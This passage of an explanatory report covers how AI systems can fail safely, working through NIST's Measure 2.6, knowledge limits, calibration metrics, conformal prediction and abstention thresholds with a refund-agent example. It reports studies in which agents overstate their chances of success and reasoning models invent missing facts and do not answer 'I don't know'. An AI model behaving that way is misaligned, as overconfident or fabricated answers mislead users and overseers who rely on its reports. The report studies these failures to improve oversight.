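# Evaluating AI systems for safe failure: graceful degradation, knowledge limits and response times

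## What it means for an AI system to fail safely

An AI system fails safely when any harm from a breakdown, a mistake or a case it cannot handle stays within what its operator, the organisation running it, has decided to tolerate. An operator that has never made that decision cannot say whether its system fails safely, however well the system performs. The idea is much older than AI. Engineers of railways, aircraft and chemical plants assume that parts will break, and they try to design the whole so that a break hurts nobody. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included the same principle in the voluntary framework for managing AI risk that it published in 2023.

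Take an online shop that uses an AI agent for refunds. The agent is a language model with access to the shop's order records and its payment service. It reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can send money back without anyone's approval. One day a customer asks for a refund on a sofa. Her former partner paid for it, he has since closed the card he used, and she would like the money in her own bank account. The shop's rules tell the agent to refund the original card. They contain nothing about closed cards or couples who have split up. The case can end in three ways:

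- Success: the agent establishes from the records who is entitled to the money and pays that person.
- Fallback: the agent stops, tells the customer that it cannot settle the request, and passes the case to a member of staff.
- Error: the agent pays the customer, and the money belonged to her former partner.

The fallback takes some staff time and a day or two of waiting. The error may cost the shop the price of the sofa, and it is hard to notice because the shop's logs show a completed refund, just as they would after a success. Engineers call this a silent failure. A success rate does not distinguish fallbacks from errors. Suppose that two agents each settle 90 cases out of 100 correctly, and that one refers the remaining ten to staff while the other pays ten wrong people. Their success rates are identical, but most shopkeepers would prefer the first. Fallbacks also make an agent less useful,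 and a shop would have no reason to run one that referred every request to staff, even though it would never pay the wrong person.

### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably rely on a computer system, describes problems more precisely as faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) collected the field's main definitions and classed all three as threats to dependability. In ordinary engineering usage, each can cause the next. A fault is a defect or abnormal condition, such as a cracked part or a wrong line of code. An error is the incorrect internal state that results when the fault takes effect. A failure occurs when the error affects the system's external behavior and the system, in the words of the lecture slides *Dependability foundations*,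 "stops delivering the intended service".

At the shop, the fault might be a mix-up of two database fields that makes the agent read the delivery name instead of the payer's name. For most orders the names match, so the fault has no effect. Then somebody sends a lamp as a gift and asks for a refund, and the agent's working record now holds the wrong payee, which is an error. A check that compares the payee with the cardholder before money moves would catch it. Without that check, the recipient of the gift gets the refund, which is a failure. The shop can step in at several points in this chain, by repairing the database, catching the wrong record or limiting the size of the payment.

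This scheme is a little awkward to apply to language models. A model can misread a customer's message even when no component has broken, and the cause may lie in its training, its instructions or the message itself. An engineer can often confidently identify the error and the failure but only guess at the fault.

People who score the output of AI systems also use "error" to mean a wrong result, as in the list of outcomes above, whereas a dependability engineer would call the wrong payment a failure.

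A referral to staff is a failure if the shop wanted the agent to settle every request, but it is correct behavior if the shop specified that the agent should settle routine requests and refer the others. An operator that writes this fallback into the specification can test for it and treat a missing referral as a defect.

### Safe states and how systems reach them

After a fault, a system is in a safe state if the remaining risk is acceptable. For a train, this usually means standing still with the brakes on. In a fail-safe design, the fault itself puts the system in that state. On many trains, air pressure in a pipe running the length of the train keeps the brakes off, so if a hose bursts, the brakes come on without any action by the driver.

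An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait, so its designers aim for fail-operational behaviour, meaning the system keeps doing its essential work after a fault. A twin-engined airliner that loses one engine can fly on and land with the other. Graceful degradation lies between stopping and carrying on. The system loses function gradually and visibly as conditions worsen, and keeps the most important functions longest. A car with a faulty engine sensor may reduce engine power and light a warning lamp while the brakes and steering work as before, so the driver can still get home and knows why the car is slow.

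The refund agent could use any of these designs. The shop could make the agent fail-safe by letting its permission to pay lapse unless a fraud check keeps renewing it. A second payment provider would make the refund service fail-operational by letting it keep paying refunds if the first provider failed. And if the order database went down, the agent could stop paying refunds but keep answering questions about the returns policy, with a notice that refunds are delayed.

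The safe way to fail depends on the task. Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of a country and gets no answer loses a few seconds. But if a parent asks an AI medical assistant what to do about a child who has swallowed a button battery, a bare refusal uses up time the child may not have. A better fallback would be a fixed instruction to call the emergency services, which the system can give without assessing the child's condition. A developer who counts every refusal as safe in testing will miss this kind of failure.

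*Load-Bearing*, a study of AI in critical infrastructure for the Carnegie Endowment (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), compares a failing model at a bank, which may produce a needless fraud alert, with a failing control system at an electricity or water utility, which may cut off the supply. Switching off the AI component is therefore safe for the utility only if something else can maintain the supply.

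For the refund agent, doing nothing is usually close to safe, since the money stays where it was and staff can pay it later. But if the agent cancels an order and then loses its connection before sending the refund, stopping there leaves the customer with neither the sofa nor the money. The shop therefore has to define a safe state for each step of the procedure. After a cancellation, that could mean reinstating the order or holding the refund in a queue that a person checks the same day.

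US bank supervisors reason in a similar way about how much control a system needs. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026) suggests that a bank's controls could grow stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase, with less weight given to its technical sophistication. In the regulator's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. On that view, the refund agent deserves attention because it can move money, and this would still be true if a few hand-written rules replaced its language model.

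### Reliability, robustness, resilience and safety

A system can easily have one of these four properties and lack another. People often use all four words to mean roughly "works well", so a good result on a test of one property can make them wrongly confident about another.

Reliability means doing the required task without failure, under stated conditions, over repeated use. A reliable system can still be unsafe if its specification is wrong. Suppose the shop's rules require the agent to pay each refund to the card most recently added to the customer's account. An agent that follows this rule ten thousand times without error is perfectly reliable by the shop's specification, but anyone who steals a customer's password can add a card, request a refund and collect the money. Conversely, an agent that crashes on every third request is unreliable, but it is fairly safe if it always crashes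 before it touches any money and always leaves a note for staff.

Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs, tools or surroundings change. If the agent works reliably with typed English but performs badly when customers send screenshots or write in Portuguese, it is reliable under the stated conditions but not robust. A robust agent can still be unsafe. If the fraud-checking service goes down and the agent keeps paying refunds at its usual speed, a chart of refunds per hour shows no change. A more fragile agent that stalled whenever the check was unavailable would probably lose the shop less money.

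The OCC usefully describes resilience as the ability to detect, contain, recover from and remediate failures while critical business continues. But recovery can also cause harm. An agent that restarts ten seconds after a crash looks resilient, but if it then processes its queue from the beginning, the quick restart could lead it to pay forty customers a second time. It would have been safer, though less resilient, if it had stayed down until a person checked it.

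Safety concerns whether a system causes harm, regardless of how well the service is working. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, a news report on NIST's plans for handling AI incidents, notes that a technically secure system can still do harm through incorrect outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions. The wrongly paid sofa is an example, since nobody broke into the system.

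### What NIST asks for in Measure 2.6

The core of NIST's framework has four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, "map" covers its account of the system's context and risks, "measure" covers how it tests and tracks those risks, and "manage" covers what it does about them. Each function contains numbered subcategories, which briefly state results the organisation should achieve. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) places safe failure in subcategory Measure 2.6.

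Under the opening sentence, the system should be "evaluated regularly for safety risks" that the organisation has identified through the map function. A single round of tests before launch is therefore not enough. But if nobody at the shop has written down that a thief might add a card to a stolen account, a tester has no reason under this sentence to look for it. Under Measure 1.1, another subcategory, organisations document the risks that they will not or cannot measure, but a risk that nobody has thought of will be missing from that record too.

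The system must also be "demonstrated to be safe". The organisation that deploys it has to provide the evidence, and a lack of known accidents would hardly count. NIST does not specify how much evidence is enough, but Measure 2.3 does call for performance to be measured under "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". A trial on tidy sample messages would therefore show little about how the system would perform in a shop whose customers send angry fragments and photographs of receipts.

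The same sentence adds that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The organisation determines and documents its own tolerance under Map 1.5. The same agent with the same record could therefore pass at a shop that accepts wrong payments of up to $200 and fail at one that accepts only $20. An obvious objection is that the customer whose money goes astray had no part in choosing the limit. NIST does provide for consulting users and affected communities in Measure 1.3, but only as far as the organisation's risk tolerance makes it necessary, so the decision still rests with the operator.

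The next requirement is that "it can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". NIST is right to list this separately from being safe, because an agent might err so rarely that its average losses look tolerable and still have nothing to prevent a very large payment when it does err. The word "particularly" means the requirement also covers failures unrelated to what the agent knows, such as a payment service that stops responding. "Made to operate" seems to cover both the customer who talks the agent into an unsuitable case and the manager who extends it to a new line of products without testing.

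According to the last sentence of Measure 2.6, safety metrics should reflect "system reliability and robustness, real-time monitoring, and response times for AI system failures". The sentence gives no thresholds, units or formulas. A laboratory can estimate reliability and robustness by running the agent many times under fixed and varied conditions, but monitoring and response times depend on alarms, staff and who is on duty at night. Only the shop can supply those figures, not the developer who sells the model, so Measure 2.6 applies to the software and the people together. NIST covers resilience with security in Measure 2.7, and lists suggested actions for organisations in a companion Playbook.

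NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes use of the framework as voluntary, gives its release date as 26 January 2023 and says a revision is under way. Organisations may also choose among the subcategories, so a company can truthfully say it uses the framework without applying Measure 2.6. A notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) says the White House instructed the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Measure 2.6 mentions none of these, so the instruction gives no reason to expect its wording to change, although the revision may go further than the instruction.

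NIST has begun work on a "profile" that will adapt its general framework to operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply. Sheh and Stanley (2026) describe the plan in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note that NIST released on 7 April. They list graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's stringent requirements, along with deterministic behaviour and explainability. Their examples include optimisation software that degrades gracefully and transparently while alerting human supervisors, and robots with deterministic fail-safe controllers, which respond to a given fault in the same way every time.

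The note does not define either term, but it lists harmonising definitions among the profile's tasks. NIST's *Concept Note* page invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will comment on the work. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), takes its title from the current US administration's name for AI. The page still listed the concept note after an update on 30 September 2026. NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile or of the revised framework since.

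### Knowledge limits

Measure 2.6 uses the term "knowledge limits" without explaining it. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) explain it in an earlier NIST report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They propose that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output. The aim is to prevent the system from giving a judgment when one would be inappropriate.

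Their example is a program that identifies bird species. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the request is outside the program's domain, and the program should respond that the picture contains no bird. If a user submits a picture of a bird too blurred to identify, the request is within the domain, but the program's confidence in its most likely answer falls below an internal threshold. The program should then respond that the picture contains a bird but the image is too poor to identify the species.

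The two conditions need different remedies. A sharper photograph may let the program identify the blurred bird, but it won't help with the apple, which isn't a bird. The apple can also be more dangerous, because a program that must always choose from a list of birds might label a red apple a cardinal with high confidence, and a check on confidence alone would let that answer through. Likewise, writing down the intended uses doesn't by itself protect an operator against the blurred bird, which falls within those uses.

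Both situations arise at the shop. A customer who has bought two blue lamps and wants a refund for "the blue lamp" is making the kind of request the agent was designed to handle. The agent's confidence is too low for it to act, but asking for the order number will probably resolve the ambiguity. The sofa request is harder because the shop wrote no rule for a closed card and a separated couple. That puts the request outside the design conditions, even if the model assigns a probability of 99% to one payee. Asking the customer more questions might establish the facts, but it would not give the agent authority to decide between two people's claims.

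Phillips and colleagues wrote their principles for the people who receive explanations and expressly excluded the use of systems in deployment. NIST's later framework applies the idea to systems about to go live, where a wrong judgment can trigger an action. When the bird program is beyond its limits, it only has to withhold a name, whereas the refund agent has to withhold a payment and perhaps deal with steps it has already taken.

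Phillips and colleagues also warn that describing a system's limits can expose its inner workings, especially in combination with other explanations. If a refund agent tells customers that staff review every refund above $100, a fraudster will ask for $99 to avoid review. The shop can reduce this risk by telling customers only that a person will look at the case and sharing the exact rule only with its staff.

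Those staff do need the rule. Under Map 2.2 of the framework, an organisation documents the system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output, in enough detail to support their decisions. A manager can use this document to decide not to connect the agent to a new product line, but it cannot stop a payment when a strange request comes in. To stop the payment, the agent or some check around it has to detect, from the message and the available records, that the request is beyond the system's limits.

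## How a system can recognise that a case lies beyond its knowledge

An AI system can reach the limit of its knowledge for three reasons, and a warning signal that catches one may miss the others. First, the input may be unlike the system's training data. A furniture shop that starts selling concert tickets will soon get a refund request for a postponed show, which may resemble nothing in its AI agent's training or testing. Second, the question may have no determinate answer, as when a customer who bought two blue lamps asks for a refund on "the blue lamp". A better model would not change that. Third, the task may be too hard for the system. Suppose a customer returns three of five items from an order that she paid for partly with a gift card and partly in another currency, after a discount that applied only above a minimum spend. A patient bookkeeper could work out the correct refund, but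 the agent may get it wrong.

The remedies differ too. The shop has to write a policy for tickets and ask about the lamp, while a calculator or a stronger model might be enough for the mixed refund.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Most warning signals produce a number for each case, such as an 80% chance of success. To check whether the number is useful, the shop can have staff judge whether the agent handled each of a few hundred past cases correctly, then compare their verdicts with the numbers. This comparison can test calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the observed success rate, and discrimination, which is how well the confidence score ranks successes above failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure both, along with a score that combines them.

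The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts $N$ cases into $B$ bins by confidence, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin, the tester takes the gap between the mean confidence $\bar{c}_b$ and the share of successes $\bar{y}_b$, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases $n_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{c}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

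The best possible expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose an agent reports 82% confidence on half of its cases and gets all of them right, and reports 88% on the other half and gets 70% right. With bins ten percentage points wide, both halves fall into the same bin, where mean confidence and success rate are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. With bins five points wide, the halves fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.18.

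The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve shows, for every possible cut-off, what share of the successes and what share of the failures would pass it. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. For $n_+$ successes ($y=1$) and $n_-$ failures ($y=0$):

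$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\left(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that every success ranks above every failure.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

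$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Suppose an agent reports 80% confidence on each of 100 tasks and gets 80 of them right. All the cases fall into one bin, where confidence equals the success rate, so the ECE is zero. Every success has the same confidence as every failure, so the AUROC is 0.5. Each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the squared error and each failure adds 0.8² = 0.64, for a total of 16 and a Brier score of 0.16. The agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shop identify which 20 refunds will go wrong. The table compares it with two other agents that also get 80 tasks right.

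| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 95% on 80 tasks (76 right), 20% on the other 20 (4 right) | 0 | 0.875 | 0.07 |
| 99% on every success, 98% on every failure | 0.188 | 1 | 0.192 |

The agent that never reports less than 98% has the worst calibration and the worst Brier score. But a shop that knew this could set a cut-off at 98.5% and catch every failure. A developer can also repair the agent's calibration by mapping its numbers onto observed success rates. This mapping would not help the agent that reports 80% every time, because all its cases would still get the same number.

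The Brier score has the advantage of rewarding honest probabilities. If the true chance of success is $q$ and the agent reports $p$, its expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The remaining term, $q(1-q)$, depends only on how uncertain the outcome is, so the score also favours agents that rarely fail. An agent that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% on every task scores 0.0475. That beats the 0.07 in the table, although this agent gives no warning at all.

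### Operating-range checks and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

The simplest check compares facts about a request with the operating range, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. Ordinary code can do this before the message reaches the model, using the product category, the amount, the language and the state of the payment card. Phillips and colleagues also count cases that a system was not "approved" to handle as beyond its limits. The organisation decides what to approve, and a model cannot infer that decision from the customer's message, so the operating range has to state it. In the sofa case, checking the payment record would reveal the closed card and stop the refund, however confident the model was.

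Such a check covers only conditions that somebody thought to write down and that software can read from a record. The couple's separation appears only in the customer's words. If the shop uses a language model to extract it, the model's mistakes will carry over into the check. A range check also cannot detect that an ordinary-looking request involves arithmetic the agent cannot do.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are meant to catch cases that nobody specified in advance. Researchers developed many of them for image classifiers and call the unfamiliar inputs "out of distribution". Some detectors use the classifier's features, which are the numbers a neural network computes from an image before it chooses a label. They flag an image if its features are far from those of the training images. Other detectors use the classifier's output and flag an image if even the most probable label has a low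 probability.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither quantity measures whether an input comes from a new source. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector based on distance between features separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so it placed them close together. With larger networks, they trained a separate classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector would have, and even this could not cleanly separate the harder sets. Restricting the distance measure to the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but those features changed with the kind of unfamiliar image, so a developer would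 need to know in advance which kind to expect.

A detector that relies on the classifier's output can also raise a false alarm when a blurred but familiar picture leaves that output split between two labels, and it can miss an unfamiliar picture that gets a confident label. *CORE* (2026) attributes these misses to the way a classifier computes its output. The computation keeps only the part of the features that helps to choose between the known labels, so the detector cannot pick up anything unusual in the rest.

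These experiments concern image classifiers, which are only loosely comparable to language models. A shop could hardly tell what lies outside a language model's training text, because the text is so broad and the shop usually can't inspect it. The shop could instead compare each new message with the requests it has already received. This would probably flag the first concert ticket but might well miss the sofa, because a message about a sofa, a card and a refund closely resembles thousands of routine ones.

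### Output probabilities and repeated samples

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Developers can use these probabilities as a warning signal, for instance by measuring perplexity, which rises as the model gives lower probabilities to the text it produces. But much of the uncertainty in a sentence is about wording. A model may give similar probabilities to "refund" and "repayment" and then give a high probability to the wrong amount. Customers of many commercial models also cannot see these probabilities.

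In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared several signals on research questions that require long web searches or expert knowledge. They used five models with published parameters, which gave them access to token probabilities, and ran each model eight times per question. Perplexity at the last step had an AUROC of 0.85 for one combination of model and question set and 0.48 for another. A developer who had tested it only on the first combination would have greatly overestimated its performance on the second.

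A developer can also look for signs of uncertainty by running the same request several times and measuring how far the answers agree, often after grouping answers that mean the same thing. This can expose an ambiguous request, since some runs may choose one blue lamp and some the other. The method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. If the agent's database supplies the delivery name in place of the payer's name, eight runs will give the same wrong person. An agent that moves money must do these runs as rehearsals, without access to the payment service.

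Li, Yu and colleagues tested agreement on two of their models and found that it usually ranked cases less well than asking the model for its confidence. For GLM-4.7 on English web-search questions, the best agreement measure scored 0.84 and stated confidence scored 0.92. On a set of expert-level exam questions, agreement did better, scoring 0.82 against 0.74 for stated confidence. The extra runs take considerable computation, so a developer would have to test whether they improve results enough to justify it on the task at hand.

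### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a score of this kind into a set of possible answers with a statistical guarantee. Suppose the shop wants the agent to identify the rightful payee of each refund and will tolerate a set that omits the right person in at most 10% of cases. It collects $n$ past refunds for which staff have established the correct payee. For each, it computes a score that is high when the model did badly, such as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct payee. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $k$ as its threshold, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated miss rate:

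$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past refunds and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 90th score. When a new request $X$ arrives, the agent computes a score for each candidate payee and keeps those at or below the threshold. The resulting set $C(X)$ contains the correct payee $Y$ with a known minimum probability:

$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

Statisticians call this probability "coverage". In work on systems that may decline to answer, "coverage" usually means the share of cases that the system answers. A set with one name suggests a clear case, and a set with three suggests an unclear one.

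The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the old cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling in the lowest 90. This holds whatever the quality of the model, but a poor model meets the guarantee by producing large, unhelpful sets.

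Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all requests. If nine orders in ten are ordinary purchases with 95% coverage and the tenth is a gift with 45%, overall coverage is still 90%. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to sets with only one name, which are the cases where a shop would most want to pay automatically. And the correct answer has to be among the candidates. If the sofa money should be split equally between the former partners, a list of individual payees cannot contain the right outcome.

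Exchangeability fails when new cases differ systematically from the old ones. The shop might calibrate the agent on furniture and then sell tickets, or a fraudster might study the agent and send only the kinds of request that it gets wrong. The shop can also break the assumption by accident if staff establish the correct payee only for cases that customers complained about, since those cases don't represent ordinary business. The new score is then no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and the method may produce a single wrong name far more than 10% of the time. Conformal prediction is useful for hard cases of a familiar kind, but its guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar ones. Fresh calibration cases restore the guarantee after a change, but the shop has to notice the change first, because the procedure doesn't detect it.

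### How well stated confidence predicts success

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own estimate. A developer adds a line to the instructions asking for a probability of success from 0 to 100. This works with any model, including those whose token probabilities are unavailable. But the number is generated text, and only testing can show how closely it matches the model's chance of being right.

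ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. Some questions needed spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A guesser who picks one of four options at random and reports 25% would expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. So the best models can give useful probabilities on short questions, though a single volunteer is a thin basis for comparison with people.

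Results are much worse when the model has to complete a long task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. They asked a second agent, built on the same model, to review each solution and estimate the chance that it was correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but the actual success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The AUROCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.58.

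For GPT-5.2-Codex, the researchers rescaled the estimates to match observed success rates, and the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. This kind of rescaling doesn't change the order of the cases, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. The rescaled estimates are much like those of the agent that reports 80% on everything. They are almost perfectly calibrated, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the ECE, but they give very little information about which solutions are wrong.

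Seeing the finished code did not improve the estimates either. Estimates made before any code existed had slightly higher AUROCs for all three models (0.53 to 0.64), though with only 100 tasks the differences could be chance. In one task, the agent correctly named the main difficulty beforehand and estimated a 45% chance of success, but raised its estimate to 82% after reading a plausible but wrong solution. Instructing the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell about equally on good and bad solutions, which improves calibration but not discrimination. For the other two models, they fell more on bad solutions, though this difference could also be chance.

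Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the same overconfidence on 1,140 short programming tasks, although most models were better than chance at ranking the tasks by their likelihood of success. They also offered the models contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models' decisions to accept or decline were broadly rational given their own estimates of success, so the losses came mainly from estimates that were too high. After several failures, some models declined many more contracts and earned more, but they became only slightly better at telling which contracts to decline.

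In longer tasks, it matters when the agent is asked for its confidence. Li, Yu and colleagues asked for a confidence figure at every step of an agent's search. Stated confidence at the end had a mean AUROC of 0.85, but no signal exceeded 0.60 halfway through, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. The researchers attribute this gap to changes of direction. On one set of web-search questions, the agent abandoned its line of search at least once in 87% of attempts, and confidence in an abandoned line is a poor guide to the final answer. For the refund agent, this suggests asking for confidence after it has settled on a payee and an amount but before it sends the money.

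The 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the near-chance figures of Kaddour and colleagues, who also asked at the end. The studies used different models, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. An agent searching for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate can check a candidate against each clue, whereas wrong code can look exactly like correct code until somebody runs the tests. Refunds include both kinds of case. The agent can match an order number against the records, but it has no comparable way to check whether a customer's account of her separation is true.

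The evidence is mixed on whether better models are also better at judging their own work. On command-line tasks, *Blind Spots* (2026) found that the small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 percentage points and the much stronger GLM-5.2 by 13. On a harder set, the overestimates grew to 41 and 15 points. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on 300 questions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than a 32-billion-parameter model but had about twice the calibration error (0.248 against 0.125). In a medical test, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) also found that a more accurate model had a lower AUROC than a less accurate one, but the two models made only about four and six mistakes in 108 answers, far too few to support a general conclusion.

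Tests of more recent models are scarce. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol reported 98% confidence on average and got 97% right, while Claude Fable 5 reported 89% and also got 97% right. He reports that on a harder test, with the relevant documents buried in a large folder, the models were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Sánchez works for a company that is developing such audits, and several of his conclusions changed with the grading method, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to assume that newer models have solved the problem.

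Developers can train agents to give better confidence estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent according to how well its stated confidence matched the outcome. In two text-based game environments, the agent learned to identify earlier which tasks it would fail, without completing fewer tasks. It did not clearly learn which of several attempts at the same task would fail, and results in a simulated web shop were inconclusive. For now, a shop should use stated confidence only to rank its own cases, and only after checking it against their outcomes. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that such scores can rank cases but are not probabilities until somebody recalibrates them.

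### Signals from inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing text, may contain information about whether it will succeed that its output does not show. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, usually a simple linear classifier, on activations from cases with known outcomes. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the activations after the model had processed a question but before it began to answer. Probes trained on trivia predicted correctness on other sets of factual questions better than the models' stated confidence did. The probes' predictions were considerably weaker on mathematical problems.

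Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on mathematics and programming. For GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics, the probe's AUROC was 0.78 when the model reasoned briefly. When the model reasoned at length, its success rate rose from 87% to 92%, but the probe's AUROC fell to 0.64. This may be because a long chain of reasoning leaves more of the outcome undecided when the probe takes its reading. A more complex probe raised the AUROC to 0.76 in the same comparison. In a related test, probes predicted how hard people find a problem more accurately than how often the model would solve it. A probe could therefore flag problems that look difficult to a person and miss those that are difficult only for the model.

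*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, on mathematical problems that had no determinate answer because they lacked a necessary fact or contained some other flaw. Although instructed to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, the models did so in only 17% to 54% of cases. In the rest, they either invented the missing information, such as a handling charge that the problem never mentioned, or kept reasoning until they ran out of space, sometimes after writing that the problem might lack information.

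The researchers then trained probes on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. By the end of the reasoning, the probes for most models could tell them apart with more than 80% accuracy. When the researchers interrupted a model that was repeating itself and asked for an immediate answer, it often replied correctly that it did not know. They conclude that the models recognise the flaw internally but fail to act on it.

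That reading is plausible, but the probe result alone does not establish it. The probe shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but the model may not use it. The unsolvable problems were made by altering solvable ones, so the probe might partly detect traces of the editing. When asked midway through to explain why a problem was unsolvable, the models were often correct, but the question presupposes that something is wrong with the problem. The interrupted models are better evidence, because the researchers did not tell them that the problem was flawed.

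An operator could use the signal either way. When Liu and colleagues monitored it during reasoning and intervened, the weakest model's rate of correct refusals rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only about one percentage point. To do the same, a shop would need access to the model's activations, which most commercial suppliers do not provide. Unanswerable requests would also make up a much smaller share of its work than of the balanced sets researchers use to train probes. Suppose that 50 of its 1,000 weekly requests have no determinate answer and that a probe is right 80% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 40 of the 50 but also flag 190 of the 950 requests that the agent could have settled.

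## What a system should do at its limit: answer, decline or refer

Whether a probe that stops 40 unanswerable requests and 190 answerable ones is worth installing depends on how much a wrong refund and a needless referral each cost the shop. The shop can't get those figures from any warning signal.

### When an attempt is worth the risk

Let a success be worth 1 to the operator, an error 0, and a fallback some value $c$ in between. If the system has a chance $q$ of succeeding, an attempt is worth on average

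$$q\times 1+(1-q)\times 0=q$$

while declining is worth $c$ whatever happens. The system should therefore attempt the task only when $q$ exceeds $c$, which makes $c$ the abstention threshold. The rule goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters. He gave them a "reject option", so that a machine could leave a doubtful character to a person. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, cite Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections as the earliest work in this line of research.

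An operator can work out $c$ from its costs. If a success gains $S$, a fallback gains $F$ and an error loses $L$, an attempt beats a fallback when $qS-(1-q)L>F$, so the threshold is

$$c=\frac{F+L}{S+L}$$

The shop might value a referral to staff at zero ($F=0$), count $5 of saved staff time for each refund the agent settles correctly, and count the whole refund as lost when the agent pays the wrong person. For a $20 lamp, the confidence threshold is then 20/25, or 80%. For a $2,000 sofa, it is 2,000/2,005, or about 99.8%. A single threshold for all refunds would be too strict for lamps or too lax for sofas. Very few confidence scores can distinguish a 99% chance from a 99.8% chance, so a fixed limit on the refund amount is probably a better safeguard for expensive orders than a confidence threshold.

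### Errors and coverage

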